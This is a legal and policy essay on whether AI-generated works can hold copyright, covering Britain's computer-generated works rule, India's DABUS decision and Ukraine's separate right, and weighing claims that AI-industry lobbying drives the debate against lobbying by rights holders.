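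Copyright is also territorial. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a country protects foreign authors under its own rules, whether or not the work has copyright at home. An American whose picture the US Copyright Office has refused to register could therefore, in principle, sue over it in Beijing. The European Parliament warned that people may exploit such differences between legal systems, and called for international convergence.

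## Copyright without a human creator

The courts and copyright offices that have ruled on generated pictures disagree about how much a person must decide, but nearly all look for a person who decided something. Some lawyers think this is unnecessary and would give somebody the copyright even if the user determined almost nothing in the output. The United Kingdom has had a law to this effect since 1988.

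### The British rule

Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a work is normally the person who creates it. Section 9(3) makes an exception for computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, whose author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". According to Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025), another section defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates with no human author.

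The person who made the arrangements gets a weaker right than an ordinary author. It lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer generated the work, while ordinary copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. If a woman paints a picture in 2026 and dies in 2076, her copyright runs until the end of 2146. If she had only arranged for a computer to generate the picture, it would end in 2076. She would also have no moral rights, which entitle an author to be named and to object to derogatory treatment of her work.

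Ministers did not originally think a special rule was necessary. In 1985 an English judge had to decide who owned grids of letters that a computer had generated for a newspaper competition. He rejected the argument that they had no author and compared the computer to a pen. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, recounts that the government likewise advised leaving the question to ordinary principles in a 1986 white paper, and said that if nobody had used any skill or effort, there was no work that deserved copyright.

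Parliament still legislated two years later. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the minister responsible, Lord Young of Graffham, describing the bill as the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in such systems "with confidence". The government had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem.

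### Who made the arrangements

The Act does not explain what counts as an arrangement, and several people may have made necessary ones. Goold's example is *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. Robbie Barrat, a programmer, wrote the algorithm. Obvious, a French collective, trained it on old portraits, chose a frame for the result and added a line of code as a signature. The picture would not have existed without both contributions.

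According to Goold, only one case had interpreted the rule by 2021. In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (Kitchin, 2006), Nova, the maker of a coin-operated arcade pool game, accused rivals of copying it. During play, the game's software assembled each frame from pictures an artist had drawn. CMS's *Computer software copyright* explains that the High Court treated these composite frames as computer-generated works and held that the game's designer had made the necessary arrangements for them. The judge held that the player was not their author, since the player had only played the game. Nova still lost, because the rivals had not copied enough of its expression.

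The decision is hard to apply to image generators. Nova's designer had devised the look of the game and the rules for combining its parts, so each frame contained human expression even though nobody had composed that frame. When a user prompts Stable Diffusion for a picture of a weasel, the developers have drawn nothing that appears in it. The user does more than a player, because she chooses the subject. The government's 2026 report says that the author of a general-purpose system's output will usually be the person who typed the prompt. That is a sensible reading, but no court has confirmed it.

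On that reading, someone who types the prompt "a weasel on the first day of high school" and takes the first result owns the copyright in the picture for 50 years in Britain, but has none in the United States and probably none in the Czech Republic or Germany.

### An original work with no author

The rule's deeper problem is that it seems to conflict with the requirement in British copyright law that literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works be original. The government calls this an apparent contradiction. The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that an original work must express its author's intellectual creation, a test developed by the EU's top court. But section 9(3) applies only when there is no human author whose creation the work could express.

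Goold concludes that the rule is either useless or unjustified. If a generated picture must be original, somebody must have made creative choices in it, and that person already has a full copyright lasting until 70 years after their death, so has no use for the weaker right. If the picture need not be original, the rule gives someone who created nothing a monopoly over works that would otherwise be free for everyone to use.

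One way around this problem is to read "original" as meaning only "not copied" when a computer made the work. Goold objects that this makes the word mean whatever the reader chooses. He points out that the Act already uses "not copied" as a separate test for sound recordings and films, which suggests that Parliament meant something else by "original". His textual argument is strong, but a judge might be reluctant to conclude that Parliament passed a rule that can never apply, and the government thinks a court is unlikely to do so.

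Nova's frames may fit the rule best. People had drawn the parts, a program combined them, and nobody chose the final combination, so there is human expression to protect but no obvious author of the whole. A picture from a diffusion model is much harder to fit into this category, unless the user supplied her own drawings.

### The proposal to remove the rule

Several countries with legal systems derived from Britain's have similar rules. Goold lists New Zealand and Ireland, and the government's report adds India and Hong Kong. The report also lists Singapore, but that is doubtful because Singapore's highest court held in 2011 that copyright requires a human author. Ireland's position is particularly awkward because its judges must also follow the EU's test of originality. Courts in these countries have rarely had to apply these rules.

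On 18 March 2026 the British government proposed removing copyright protection for works without a human creator. Officials had asked for evidence that anyone relied on the protection, and found very little. Other rights now cover many of the materials that ministers wanted to protect in 1988, such as compilations of weather data, and computers can generate text and pictures in large quantities without the cost this once involved. The government also noted that the United States and China have no such rule and attract more investment in AI than Britain.

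In the online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered these questions did not want to keep the protection. But 41 per cent of those who said how removal would affect their own organisation expected a negative effect, often because it might cause confusion. Some respondents preferred a narrower right lasting between 2 and 10 years, and others wanted the creators of the training works to have a share in it.

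Removing the British provision for computer-generated works would have uneven results. Sound recordings and films have a separate copyright in British law that does not depend on creativity, so even a recording of birdsong qualifies. A generated video would therefore keep its protection, while a generated still picture would lose it. Someone who generated a song would still own the copyright in the recording and could stop others from copying the file, but not from singing the tune.

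Parliament would have to amend the Act, and the government has promised to keep monitoring use of the protection in the meantime. In her October letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked for an update on the government's wider work and noted that ministers had not yet said what regulatory action they intended to take. Until the law changes, section 9(3) still applies to new works.

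### India and the DABUS picture

India's Copyright Act similarly treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated text, play, tune or picture. Unlike the British Act, it does not define "computer-generated" or set a shorter term, so the ordinary Indian term of the author's life plus 60 years would presumably apply.

On 31 August 2026 the Indian Copyright Office applied this provision to Stephen Thaler's application for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", the picture he had failed to register in the United States. He named his AI system DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) as its author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Thaler said he had trained DABUS on his own photographs, selected thesaurus entries and English sentences, and that it had then generated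 the picture without a prompt or any human intervention.

The Registrar, Unnat P. Pandit, refused because an author must be a person recognised in law. Thaler pointed out that Indian law treats companies and Hindu idols as legal persons, but Pandit replied that DABUS has no such status. He also rejected the claim that whatever performs the last step in making a work must be its author. Thaler had designed DABUS, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs, so in Pandit's view he was the person who caused the work to be created.

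The Registrar found that the picture was original. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) reports that he relied on an Indian Supreme Court decision that requires a minimum degree of creativity and no copying. He found that the picture had its own arrangement of forms, colours and spatial relationships, and he found no evidence that it reproduced an earlier work. He treated authorship as a separate question, which he decided under the Act.

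This approach is close to the reading of "original" that Goold rejects. It avoids the British contradiction by testing only the picture. But a computer can produce an unfamiliar arrangement of colours by chance, so almost any uncopied output would pass. It is also the best official support so far for the distance argument, because it accepts that an uncopied picture can be original and lets the law name an owner afterwards.

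Pandit gave Thaler the chance to amend the application and refused it only after Thaler would not agree to amend it unconditionally. Pandit left open remedies based on corrected details, so Thaler might well have succeeded in India by naming himself. Thaler appealed instead. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that on 26 November the court asked the Registrar to respond and listed the case for March 2027. One of Thaler's lawyers is Ankit Sahni, whose picture *SURYAST* the US Copyright Office refused to register.

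The order leaves the ordinary user's position unclear. Thaler built, trained and ran DABUS, whereas with ChatGPT or Midjourney, a company builds and trains the system and a customer asks for the picture. The company has the better claim if designing and training the system is what causes the work to be created, but the customer does if the request is the cause. The Registrar's description of the author as the "mastermind" behind the work could apply to either, though it fits neither very well.

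The news agency ANI's appeal in its case against OpenAI, also before the Delhi High Court, concerns the use of ANI's news reports and will not settle who owns what ChatGPT returns. ANI is challenging the refusal of a preliminary order, arguing that Indian law allows only "fair dealing" and not the broader American fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

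### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine avoided the problem of originality by creating a right outside copyright. Its copyright law, in force since January 2023, covers what it calls non-original objects generated by a computer program. Such an object must differ from existing similar ones, and the program must have produced it without a person's direct participation. Works that people create with the help of computers receive ordinary copyright.

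The right lasts for 25 years and includes no moral rights. It belongs to people with rights in the program, such as its authors and owners, or to licensed users. The developer and the customer might therefore both claim the same output unless the licence specifies which of them owns the right.

| | United Kingdom | India | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | Whoever caused the work to be created | The program's author or owner, or a licensed user |
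| What the output must be | Original, in a sense no court has settled | Original, which the Copyright Office took to mean uncopied and not trivial | Different from existing similar objects |
| How long it lasts | 50 years after the year of making | No special term; ordinarily life plus 60 years | 25 years |

Ukraine's version is the most coherent of the three, because the law openly protects something that nobody authored and gives it less protection than an authored work. It also puts the distance argument into law almost exactly, since an object qualifies for the right by differing from earlier ones. But the right has effect only in Ukraine, and other countries have no treaty duty to recognise it.

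### Thaler and Abbott's case for protection

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who represents Thaler, has written the fullest defence of Thaler's position. In *Disrupting Creativity* (2023), he and Elizabeth Rothman argue that copyright exists to benefit the public by encouraging people to produce and distribute works, and that the public benefits from a good picture whether a person or a machine made it. They argue that protecting generated works would give people more reason to build creative systems, use them and publish the results. Abbott and Rothman would give the copyright to the system's owner, much as an employer owns the copyright in an employee's work.

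One answer to the objection that machines need no incentive is that people run the machines. Printing presses do not respond to incentives either, and that is not a reason to deny publishers copyright. The objection applies only to rewarding the machine itself, which Abbott does not propose. But this answer does not show that the people who build and use generators need a copyright in the output, which is an economic question that requires evidence.

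Abbott's second argument is that denying protection to generated works gives their owners a reason to hide how they made them, a point critics of the US Copyright Office also make. He would protect the work and name the system as its author. He thinks a person taking the credit would be unfair to people who do their own creative work, though it would not harm the machine.

Thaler's conduct in India suggests that he cares a great deal about this second point. The Registrar was ready to treat him as the person who caused the picture to be created, but he would not amend his application without conditions. A claimant who only wanted an incentive to build such systems would have had little reason to refuse.

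A weaker right, however, still leaves people some motive to conceal that a computer generated their work. In Britain, someone who admits that a computer generated her picture gets 50 years of protection, but if she claims to have painted it, she gets protection for her lifetime plus 70 years, as well as moral rights. Only equal protection would remove the motive entirely, and it would also place the greatest burden on everyone else. Legislators can also require people to label generated material without giving anyone a property right in it.

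### Whether the people behind the machine need an incentive

Copyright addresses the problem that a work can be much cheaper to copy than to create. Suppose a novelist needs $50,000 to spend a year writing a book. If she sells 10,000 copies, each has to bring in $5 more than it costs to print. Without copyright, a rival could copy the text without paying her and charge almost $5 less, so she might never write the book.

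Suppose someone spends an hour and $50 generating a booklet and sells 10,000 copies. To recover the $50, he must charge half a cent per copy more than the printing cost, so a rival who copies the booklet can undercut him by only half a cent. He may therefore do well without copyright. Goold argues more generally that the case for a legal monopoly weakens as the cost of making new works falls. The British government also found no clear sign of a market failure.

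Developers seem to have an incentive to build generative systems even without copyright in the outputs, because they charge for access to the model whether or not customers own what it produces. OpenAI told the British government that removing section 9(3) would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in outputs. Some customers might value a generator less if they could not own the results, but few said so in the consultation.

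The argument for protection is stronger for works that are expensive to produce even with a machine. A company might spend $1 million on computing to generate an animated film, and a pirate could copy it for nothing. But someone at the company would almost certainly choose, order and edit the scenes and write some of the dialogue, so ordinary copyright would cover much of the film. An expensive work made wholly automatically would be the exception. The EU's protection for databases, which requires a substantial investment, offers a model for protecting such a work. Neither the British rule nor Ukraine's requires any investment.

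### Cheap works and many claims

Protecting every output would also let owners claim an enormous number of works. In 2020 two American programmers and musicians, Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin, wrote software to generate every 12-beat melody drawn from eight notes. Eight choices at each of 12 positions give 8¹², or about 68.7 billion, melodies. Their program produced about 300,000 a second, so the whole set took less than three days. They gave up any rights in the melodies to protect songwriters from lawsuits over short tunes.

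Someone else could do the same and keep the rights. If novelty alone were enough for originality, that person could claim 68.7 billion British copyrights under section 9(3), each lasting 50 years. Infringement requires copying, so a songwriter who had never come across the collection would have a complete defence. She might still have to prove that she had not come across it, and George Harrison's case shows that a court can find copying that the defendant was not aware of. A company that sent automated complaints could also cause trouble without ever winning a case.

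Ordinary users would be much less aggressive than this, but there would be many more of them. Each could own the copyright in dozens of unedited pictures a day, and two who typed the same prompt with the same seed could own the rights to nearly identical pictures. If a third person copied one of these, a court would have to work out whose picture was copied.

People who want to help human artists disagree about which rule would do so. Many respondents to the British consultation thought that copyright in generated works would encourage people to produce many more of them, reducing demand for human work. Others fear that unprotected works will be so cheap that they undercut human ones. Goold replies that a plentiful supply without a monopoly is the ideal outcome under the economic theory of copyright, and that copyright has never guaranteed artists an income.

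His reply is sound as economics but will not comfort illustrators. The number of generated pictures probably depends very little on copyright, because people already make them for almost nothing. The human authorship requirement affects buyers more. A games company that wants to stop rivals from using its main character has a reason to pay a human designer if it cannot own the copyright in an unedited output. Protecting outputs would remove that reason, so on this point the requirement serves artists better.

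Leaving outputs unowned also benefits everyone who wants to reuse them. A teacher could put a generated diagram in her worksheet, and a programmer could copy generated code into his own project. But this is safe only if they know that nobody contributed protected expression to the output and that it contains none from an earlier work. Most files do not include that information, so a cautious person will treat an unlabelled picture as protected, and the public will benefit less from unowned works than it could in theory. Abbott is right that disclosure matters, and it matters just as much to people who want generated works to be free.

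### The developer's claim

A company that trains a model could also claim that its program, not the user, did most of the work. American courts have considered such claims about older software, and the idea comes from video game cases. In 1982 the federal appeals court in New York held that the maker of an arcade game had copyright in the game's sights and sounds, although the player's moves affected what appeared on the screen.

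In *Torah Soft v. Drosnin* (2001), a federal court in New York considered a program that searched the Hebrew Bible for hidden messages and displayed the results as grids of letters. Its maker, Torah Soft, sued Michael Drosnin, who wrote *The Bible Code*, over these grids. The court said that copyright in a program might extend to its output if the program did the "lion's share" of the work and the user's role was marginal. Torah Soft's claim failed because the user's role in producing a grid, which included choosing the search words, was more than marginal.

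The federal appeals court for the West Coast considered the same test in *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017). Design Data sold software for drawing the steel components of buildings. It claimed copyright in drawings that contractors had made with an unlicensed copy, but it had no evidence that its program did the lion's share of the work. A year later, in *Rearden v. Disney*, a federal judge in San Francisco rejected a similar claim about software that captures actors' facial movements. Rearden argued that characters in films such as *Beauty and the Beast* were its program's output. The judge thought the actors and directors had contributed much more than a marginal part.

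All three companies lost because their users had done too much of the work. The developer of an image generator would not have that problem with a customer who typed nine words. On a literal reading, Midjourney does the lion's share of the work on the weasel image, and the user's role is marginal.

But the test also requires the output to reflect the program's contents. People at the arcade company had designed the spaceships that players saw, whereas nobody at Midjourney designed the weasel's rucksack. Under the video game cases, copyright protects what a program's makers expressed, however little the player does, but it doesn't extend to output that they never expressed. After Thaler's defeat in Washington, a developer would also need to identify a human author for the picture, and it is no closer to doing so than the user is.

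Developers have commercial reasons not to claim authorship of their models' outputs. Customers would object to paying for pictures they did not own. A company that claimed authorship would also find it harder to blame users when an output copied somebody else's drawing.

### What the providers' terms can pass on

Most large providers have given up any claim to the output by contract. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms of use, the user owned the output as between the company and the user, and the company transferred to the user its "right, title, and interest, if any". A company cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist, so an American who relies on this clause for an unedited picture may have received no copyright. The terms also warned that other users might get similar output, which the transfer did not cover.

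The same clause could be more useful in Britain or Ukraine. If the law gives someone a right but leaves it unclear whether the developer or the customer holds it, a transfer of whatever the developer has should leave the customer with the right either way. The clause would also help a customer in India if courts there decided that the company that trained a model had caused its outputs.

Some providers claim rights in what their users generate. In 2024, the music generator Suno told customers that it owned the songs they made on free accounts and allowed only non-commercial use of them. A company can enforce such terms against a customer who accepted them, even if nobody has copyright in the song. But it would need a copyright to stop a stranger who found the song online and used it in an advertisement.

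## Whether industry lobbying drives the argument

Some critics think the distance argument is common because AI companies pay people to make it. In June 2024 the technology critic Paris Marx wrote in the newsletter Disconnect that generative AI had always depended on taking the work of billions of people from the open web, and that the industry's lobbyists were now trying to keep this legal. Marx added that anti-copyright activists, who had fought the film and music lobbies in the 2000s, had become the industry's "unlikely ally". In September 2026 Dean Ormston, who runs the Australian music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of a coordinated attempt to pressure governments into "extinguishing an obligation to pay, one country at a time", according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

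Both complaints concern training. When people extend the charge to outputs, they usually combine three claims that need separate evidence:

- AI companies lobby to have training on copyrighted works declared lawful.
- They lobby to free outputs from claims by the authors whose works trained the models.
- They lobby for copyright in the outputs.

Companies lobby publicly over how copyright applies to training. Their requests on outputs are narrower than critics suggest, and the largest developers have shown little interest in whether anyone owns the results.

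### Requests to make training lawful

When the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in August 2023, several companies argued that training was fair use. Meta told the Office that a licensing scheme would cause chaos and would pay each author very little, because of the "insignificance of any one work among an AI training set". This point is also part of the distance argument, but Meta used it to resist payment, not to claim ownership of anything. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warned that copyright liability could kill the development of models. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2023) described the trade association's members as leaders in AI innovation.

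The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple and Meta, launched the best-known campaign, "Generate and Create", on 6 June 2024 (Cho, 2024, *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use*). The campaign presented generative AI as a help to artists. The campaign's staff made its mascot, Arty Fish, with Midjourney and its theme song with Suno, according to the campaign site, Generate & Create. The first principle on the site is that generative AI generally falls under fair use.

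In October 2024, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a one-sentence statement against unlicensed AI training. Adam Eisgrau, copyright director at Chamber of Progress, replied in *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that a licensing regime would "seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law".

A year later the Chamber wrote to Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. According to a press report that Kip Currier reposted on his copyright blog, the Chamber put AI companies' possible liability at up to $1.5 trillion and called it "an existential risk". That sum equals the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 for each of 10 million works, which a court is very unlikely to award. At roughly $3,000 a book, the rate in Anthropic's settlement with authors, 10 million works would cost $30 billion, which would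 still give the industry ample reason to lobby.

Pedigo (2025) objected in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* that the Chamber wanted the White House to declare all training lawful whatever the circumstances. He works for Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers that later filed a brief against OpenAI.

OpenAI and Google asked the White House for favourable copyright rules in March 2025. In 2026 the Justice Department sided with the developers, arguing in the New York litigation against OpenAI that training is fair use. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but the administration had its own reason to agree, since it wanted American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

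The dismissal of the Register of Copyrights looks worse for the industry. President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter in May 2025, a day after her Office released a draft report that rejected some of the AI developers' arguments about training. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked the dismissal to Elon Musk, who owned an AI company and was then advising the president. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that any company asked for the dismissal.

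Developers made the same case in Britain with less success. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. In December 2024 the government said it preferred an exception for training that let copyright owners opt out. About 88 per cent of respondents to its online survey wanted to require licences in every case, and only about 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. Ministers have since backed away from it.

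### Requests about what comes out

When the Chamber of Progress announced its campaign on its website, it promised to defend fair use for AI "training and output". In August 2026 it explained part of what that means in a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, in a lawsuit by authors over language models from the company MosaicML. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) says in one heading that copyright is designed to inhibit "infringement, not creative competition".

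The brief responds to Judge Chhabria's theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* that a flood of generated books could harm the market for the originals even if the generated books copied no one. The EFF and the Chamber want judges to disregard such harm when it is speculative and the new works do not infringe.

This argument best fits the charge that companies lobby to free outputs from authors' claims. If judges accept it, authors lose one of their best arguments against training whenever the outputs are very different from their books. An author could still sue over an output that copies her expression, and the argument has a respectable basis in older law, which has never let a novelist stop other people from writing competing novels. It is fair to ask whether that rule should hold when one company can produce unlimited competing works, and the companies have an obvious interest in the answer.

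Even strong academic defenders of training do not excuse every output. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, the law professor Edward Lee argues that training serves a transformative purpose, but that courts must still judge outputs use by use once a company offers its generator to the public.

### Who asks for copyright in the outputs

AI developers do not seem to be behind the idea that outputs are new works that people can own. If they were, they should be asking legislators to protect outputs, but OpenAI told the British government that it did not need the rule on computer-generated works. Developers in general also have little to gain from a fight over ownership.

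Film studios have lobbied harder. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Disney and other large studios, told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that it saw no need for new AI legislation. It also warned of "inflexible" guidelines, according to Johnson (2023) in *MPA Sees "No Need" For New AI Copyright Legislation Or Special Rules*. The studios worried that the Office's registration rules gave too little credit to people who create with AI tools. *MPA Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office* (2023), the association's own summary, describes its members as pioneers and beneficiaries of technological innovation. The association put its views to officials again in May 2024, at a video meeting with its member studios (Sheffner, 2024, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 13, 2024*).

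Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025 over pictures of their characters. The studios want to own films made partly with AI and to stop other people from generating their characters, which are consistent business aims. These aims suggest that AI firms and copyright owners don't take opposite sides on every question.

Other copyright owners asked for less protection for AI outputs. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* quotes the Office's summary of their view that protected outputs would spread, discourage people from creating and reduce the number of human works. Marx noted that the Writers Guild of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild had supported the Office's refusals to register AI-generated works. The Copyright Alliance told the Office in 2023 that some artists avoided AI in client work because they were unsure whether they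 could own the result.

Some technology businesses want clearer ownership. Kent Keirsey sells image-generation software, so he had a commercial interest in registering his image of a stained-glass face. AIIA (2025), a submission from the Australian Information Industry Association, described AI as a tool that supports human creativity and asked officials for a clarification to assure creators that using it does not undermine their legal rights.

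The Chamber's campaign site features Elisa Shupe, a disabled veteran who used ChatGPT to write a novel. In 2024 the Copyright Office registered her selection and arrangement of the generated text, but not the sentences themselves. Each of these examples concerns a person who contributed something, and none involves a claim to copyright in the raw output of a nine-word prompt.

### The Australian dispute

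Australia has no broad fair use defence, so a developer that wants to train AI on copyrighted work there needs licences or a change in the law. Startup Daily reported that Google and OpenAI had pushed for a data-mining exception. In response to a government inquiry in September 2025, the Australian Screen Industry Guilds (2025) complained that AI had been built on stolen intellectual property. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) said authors depended on the government because they had no practical way to sue companies that operate worldwide. In October 2025 the government ruled out the exception.

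The companies then offered money and investment. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of funds for content if there was a simple way to make deals with owners. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic sought a copyright exemption. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Anthropic and other firms as "dangling billions in datacentres" in return for a carve-out. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, a law firm summary, says that Anthropic had not sought an exemption but had complained that it could not efficiently find and license the many small rights holders.

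Both descriptions may be fair. An exemption is not free if a fund pays creators, but owners lose the right to refuse in advance if a company can use their work first and they must object afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to side with the owners that month, when he said that artists must control both the use and the price of their work.

In September, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government proposals that pointed the other way. Under one option, a company that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected digitally. Under the other, collecting societies could license the work of people who were not their members. Information Age reported that OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, met officials that week. She reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training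 models in Australia until it can get past the copyright barriers.

This is good evidence of lobbying and of a company linking investment to a change in the law. It does not show that OpenAI wrote the proposals, which offered creators more than a plain exception would have. A parliamentary committee recommended in November that AI companies pay creators, four days after the law firm Shine Lawyers announced that it was investigating a possible class action. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that a payment scheme is based on the assumption that training can go ahead if companies pay, whereas creators in a class action would argue that it needed their consent. The government expects to publish draft legislation early in 2027.

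### What the spending figures cover

American law requires lobbyists to report their spending every quarter and list the subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each. The following sums therefore cover all federal lobbying, including lobbying on data centres, export rules, government contracts and safety regulation.

| Who spent it | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million |
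| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million |
| Google | First half of 2026 | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | First half of 2026 | about $5 million |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million |
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million |

The first four figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in the Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no). It says the companies wanted to limit regulation and influence rules on data centres and advanced models, but does not mention copyright. Meta's total is from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The last two rows are from the watchdog groups POGO, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and Issue One,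 in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. That is about 2.5 per cent of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic alone agreed to pay authors in a settlement. Lobbying is cheap compared with the sums at stake, so a small budget doesn't mean a company cares little about the result.

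Companies also do not have to include court briefs, advertising campaigns, grants to research groups or lobbying abroad in the totals. A filing that lists copyright as a subject shows that somebody raised it with officials, but gives little indication of how hard they pushed.

### Lobbying by rights holders

The Copyright Alliance told the U.S. Copyright Office that it represented the interests of more than 2 million individual creators and 15,000 organisations. Some of its members, including Adobe, Oracle and Getty, develop generative models. The Alliance cited a report by another rights holders' group that found copyright industries contributed more than $2.9 trillion to the American economy in 2021. That total includes businesses that depend on copyright only partly or indirectly, such as makers of computers and television sets, so it overstates what authors and artists produce.

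The Alliance also tried to change how officials talk about the subject. It objected to calling novels and photographs "data", because the word suggests facts, which nobody owns. It also objected to saying that models "learn" or "create". These objections are reasonable, since the comparison with human learning gets much of its force from the word "learning". But the Alliance's own vocabulary is just as loaded, as it says that models "ingest" works to "manufacture" output.

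Both sides appeal to American rivalry with China. OpenAI told the White House that American companies would lose the AI race if Chinese companies could train freely and they could not. The Copyright Alliance, in a campaign with the slogan "Strong IP Strong AI Strong US", argues that treating all training as fair use would let rival nations copy American works without paying.

Rights holders ran several campaigns in Australia during 2026. According to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026), APRA AMCOS led a delegation to Parliament in July and published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports that APRA AMCOS launched a petition campaign in November called "Not theirs to take", whose supporters include the record industry, the Australian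 Society of Authors and The Guardian. News companies therefore have a financial interest in a dispute they report on, as the New York Times does in its case against OpenAI.

*Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,524 adults that the record industry's association released the same month. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission, and 9 per cent wanted to remove it. The association is an interested party and chose to publish the result, but question wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

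Some claims in these campaigns are weaker. In October the News Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories told Albanese that the proposals would put Australia out of step with the United States, where companies may not use copyrighted works without restriction. This was accurate but incomplete, because two American judges had excused training on books without a licence. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote that Australia stood "virtually alone" and that only a small number of countries had adopted exceptions for training. But the European Union's exception for data mining applies in 27 countries, although lawyers dispute how far it covers generative models. Japan and Singapore also have broad exceptions.

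The coalition's letter is more useful on India, where officials had considered a compulsory licence for training. The American government, creative groups and the technology sector all opposed the plan, and India has not adopted it. Developers and copyright owners had different reasons for opposing it, but each thought it would do better in negotiation or in court.

No comparable total exists for what all rights holders spend on lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America alone has usually reported spending several million dollars a year on federal lobbying on all issues, more than OpenAI spent in the first half of 2026.

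### Defenders with reasons of their own

In November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in the New York litigation against OpenAI. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the briefs that backed OpenAI and Microsoft. Many came from businesses with an interest in the result, including Midjourney, the video generator Runway, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and technology trade associations. But the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries, the EFF and Authors Alliance, a non-profit group of writers, also supported the companies.

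Libraries have relied on fair use for decades, for instance to let scholars search scanned books, and a ruling that narrows fair use could restrict that. The EFF has opposed wider copyright since the 1990s and often fights the same companies over privacy. Its joint brief with the Chamber of Progress shows that it cooperates with the industry on this point, but is little evidence that it got its opinion from the industry.

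The law professors Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman supported neither party, although Sag's reasoning mostly favours developers. Edward Lee (2025) defended AI training before a Senate committee and has also argued that people who use prompts can be authors. His support for Jason Allen's claim over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* follows from views he had published before Allen went to court.

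Mark Lemley, who co-wrote *Fair Learning*, had a financial connection to Meta. He defended the company in the authors' lawsuit until January 2025, when he dropped it as a client because of Mark Zuckerberg's politics and conduct. He said at the time that he still thought Meta was right about copyright. But he had published *Fair Learning* before the lawsuit began, and he later co-wrote the study which found that Meta's Llama model had memorised nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, a finding that a hired advocate would have had little reason to publish.

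The push for ownership without a human author has an even less commercial source. Ryan Abbott runs the Artificial Inventor Project, whose lawyers bring Stephen Thaler's test cases without a fee. Abbott was writing about machine inventors in 2016, and Thaler applied to register his picture several years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so neither needed a large AI company to supply the idea.

Officials were considering the question before today's industry existed. In 2019, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office requested comments on questions including whether a work made by AI without human expression should qualify for copyright. The Motion Picture Association (2020) was among the respondents, most of whom said no. The distance argument relies on even older legal rules. The Supreme Court defined originality in the telephone directory case in 1991, and the principle that copyright does not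 protect ideas goes back to the nineteenth century.

The Illusion of More's *Chamber of Progress*, a critical blog post, calls the Chamber's campaign "worn-out rhetoric" from earlier fights over online platforms. Technology companies funded some of those fights, so an argument can be old and still reflect industry influence. Industries also shaped existing copyright law. The legal historian Jessica Litman showed that Congress left much of the drafting of the 1976 Act to negotiations among publishers, studios, broadcasters and other interested industries. If lobbying were enough to discredit a legal rule, it would discredit much of the statute that authors now rely on.

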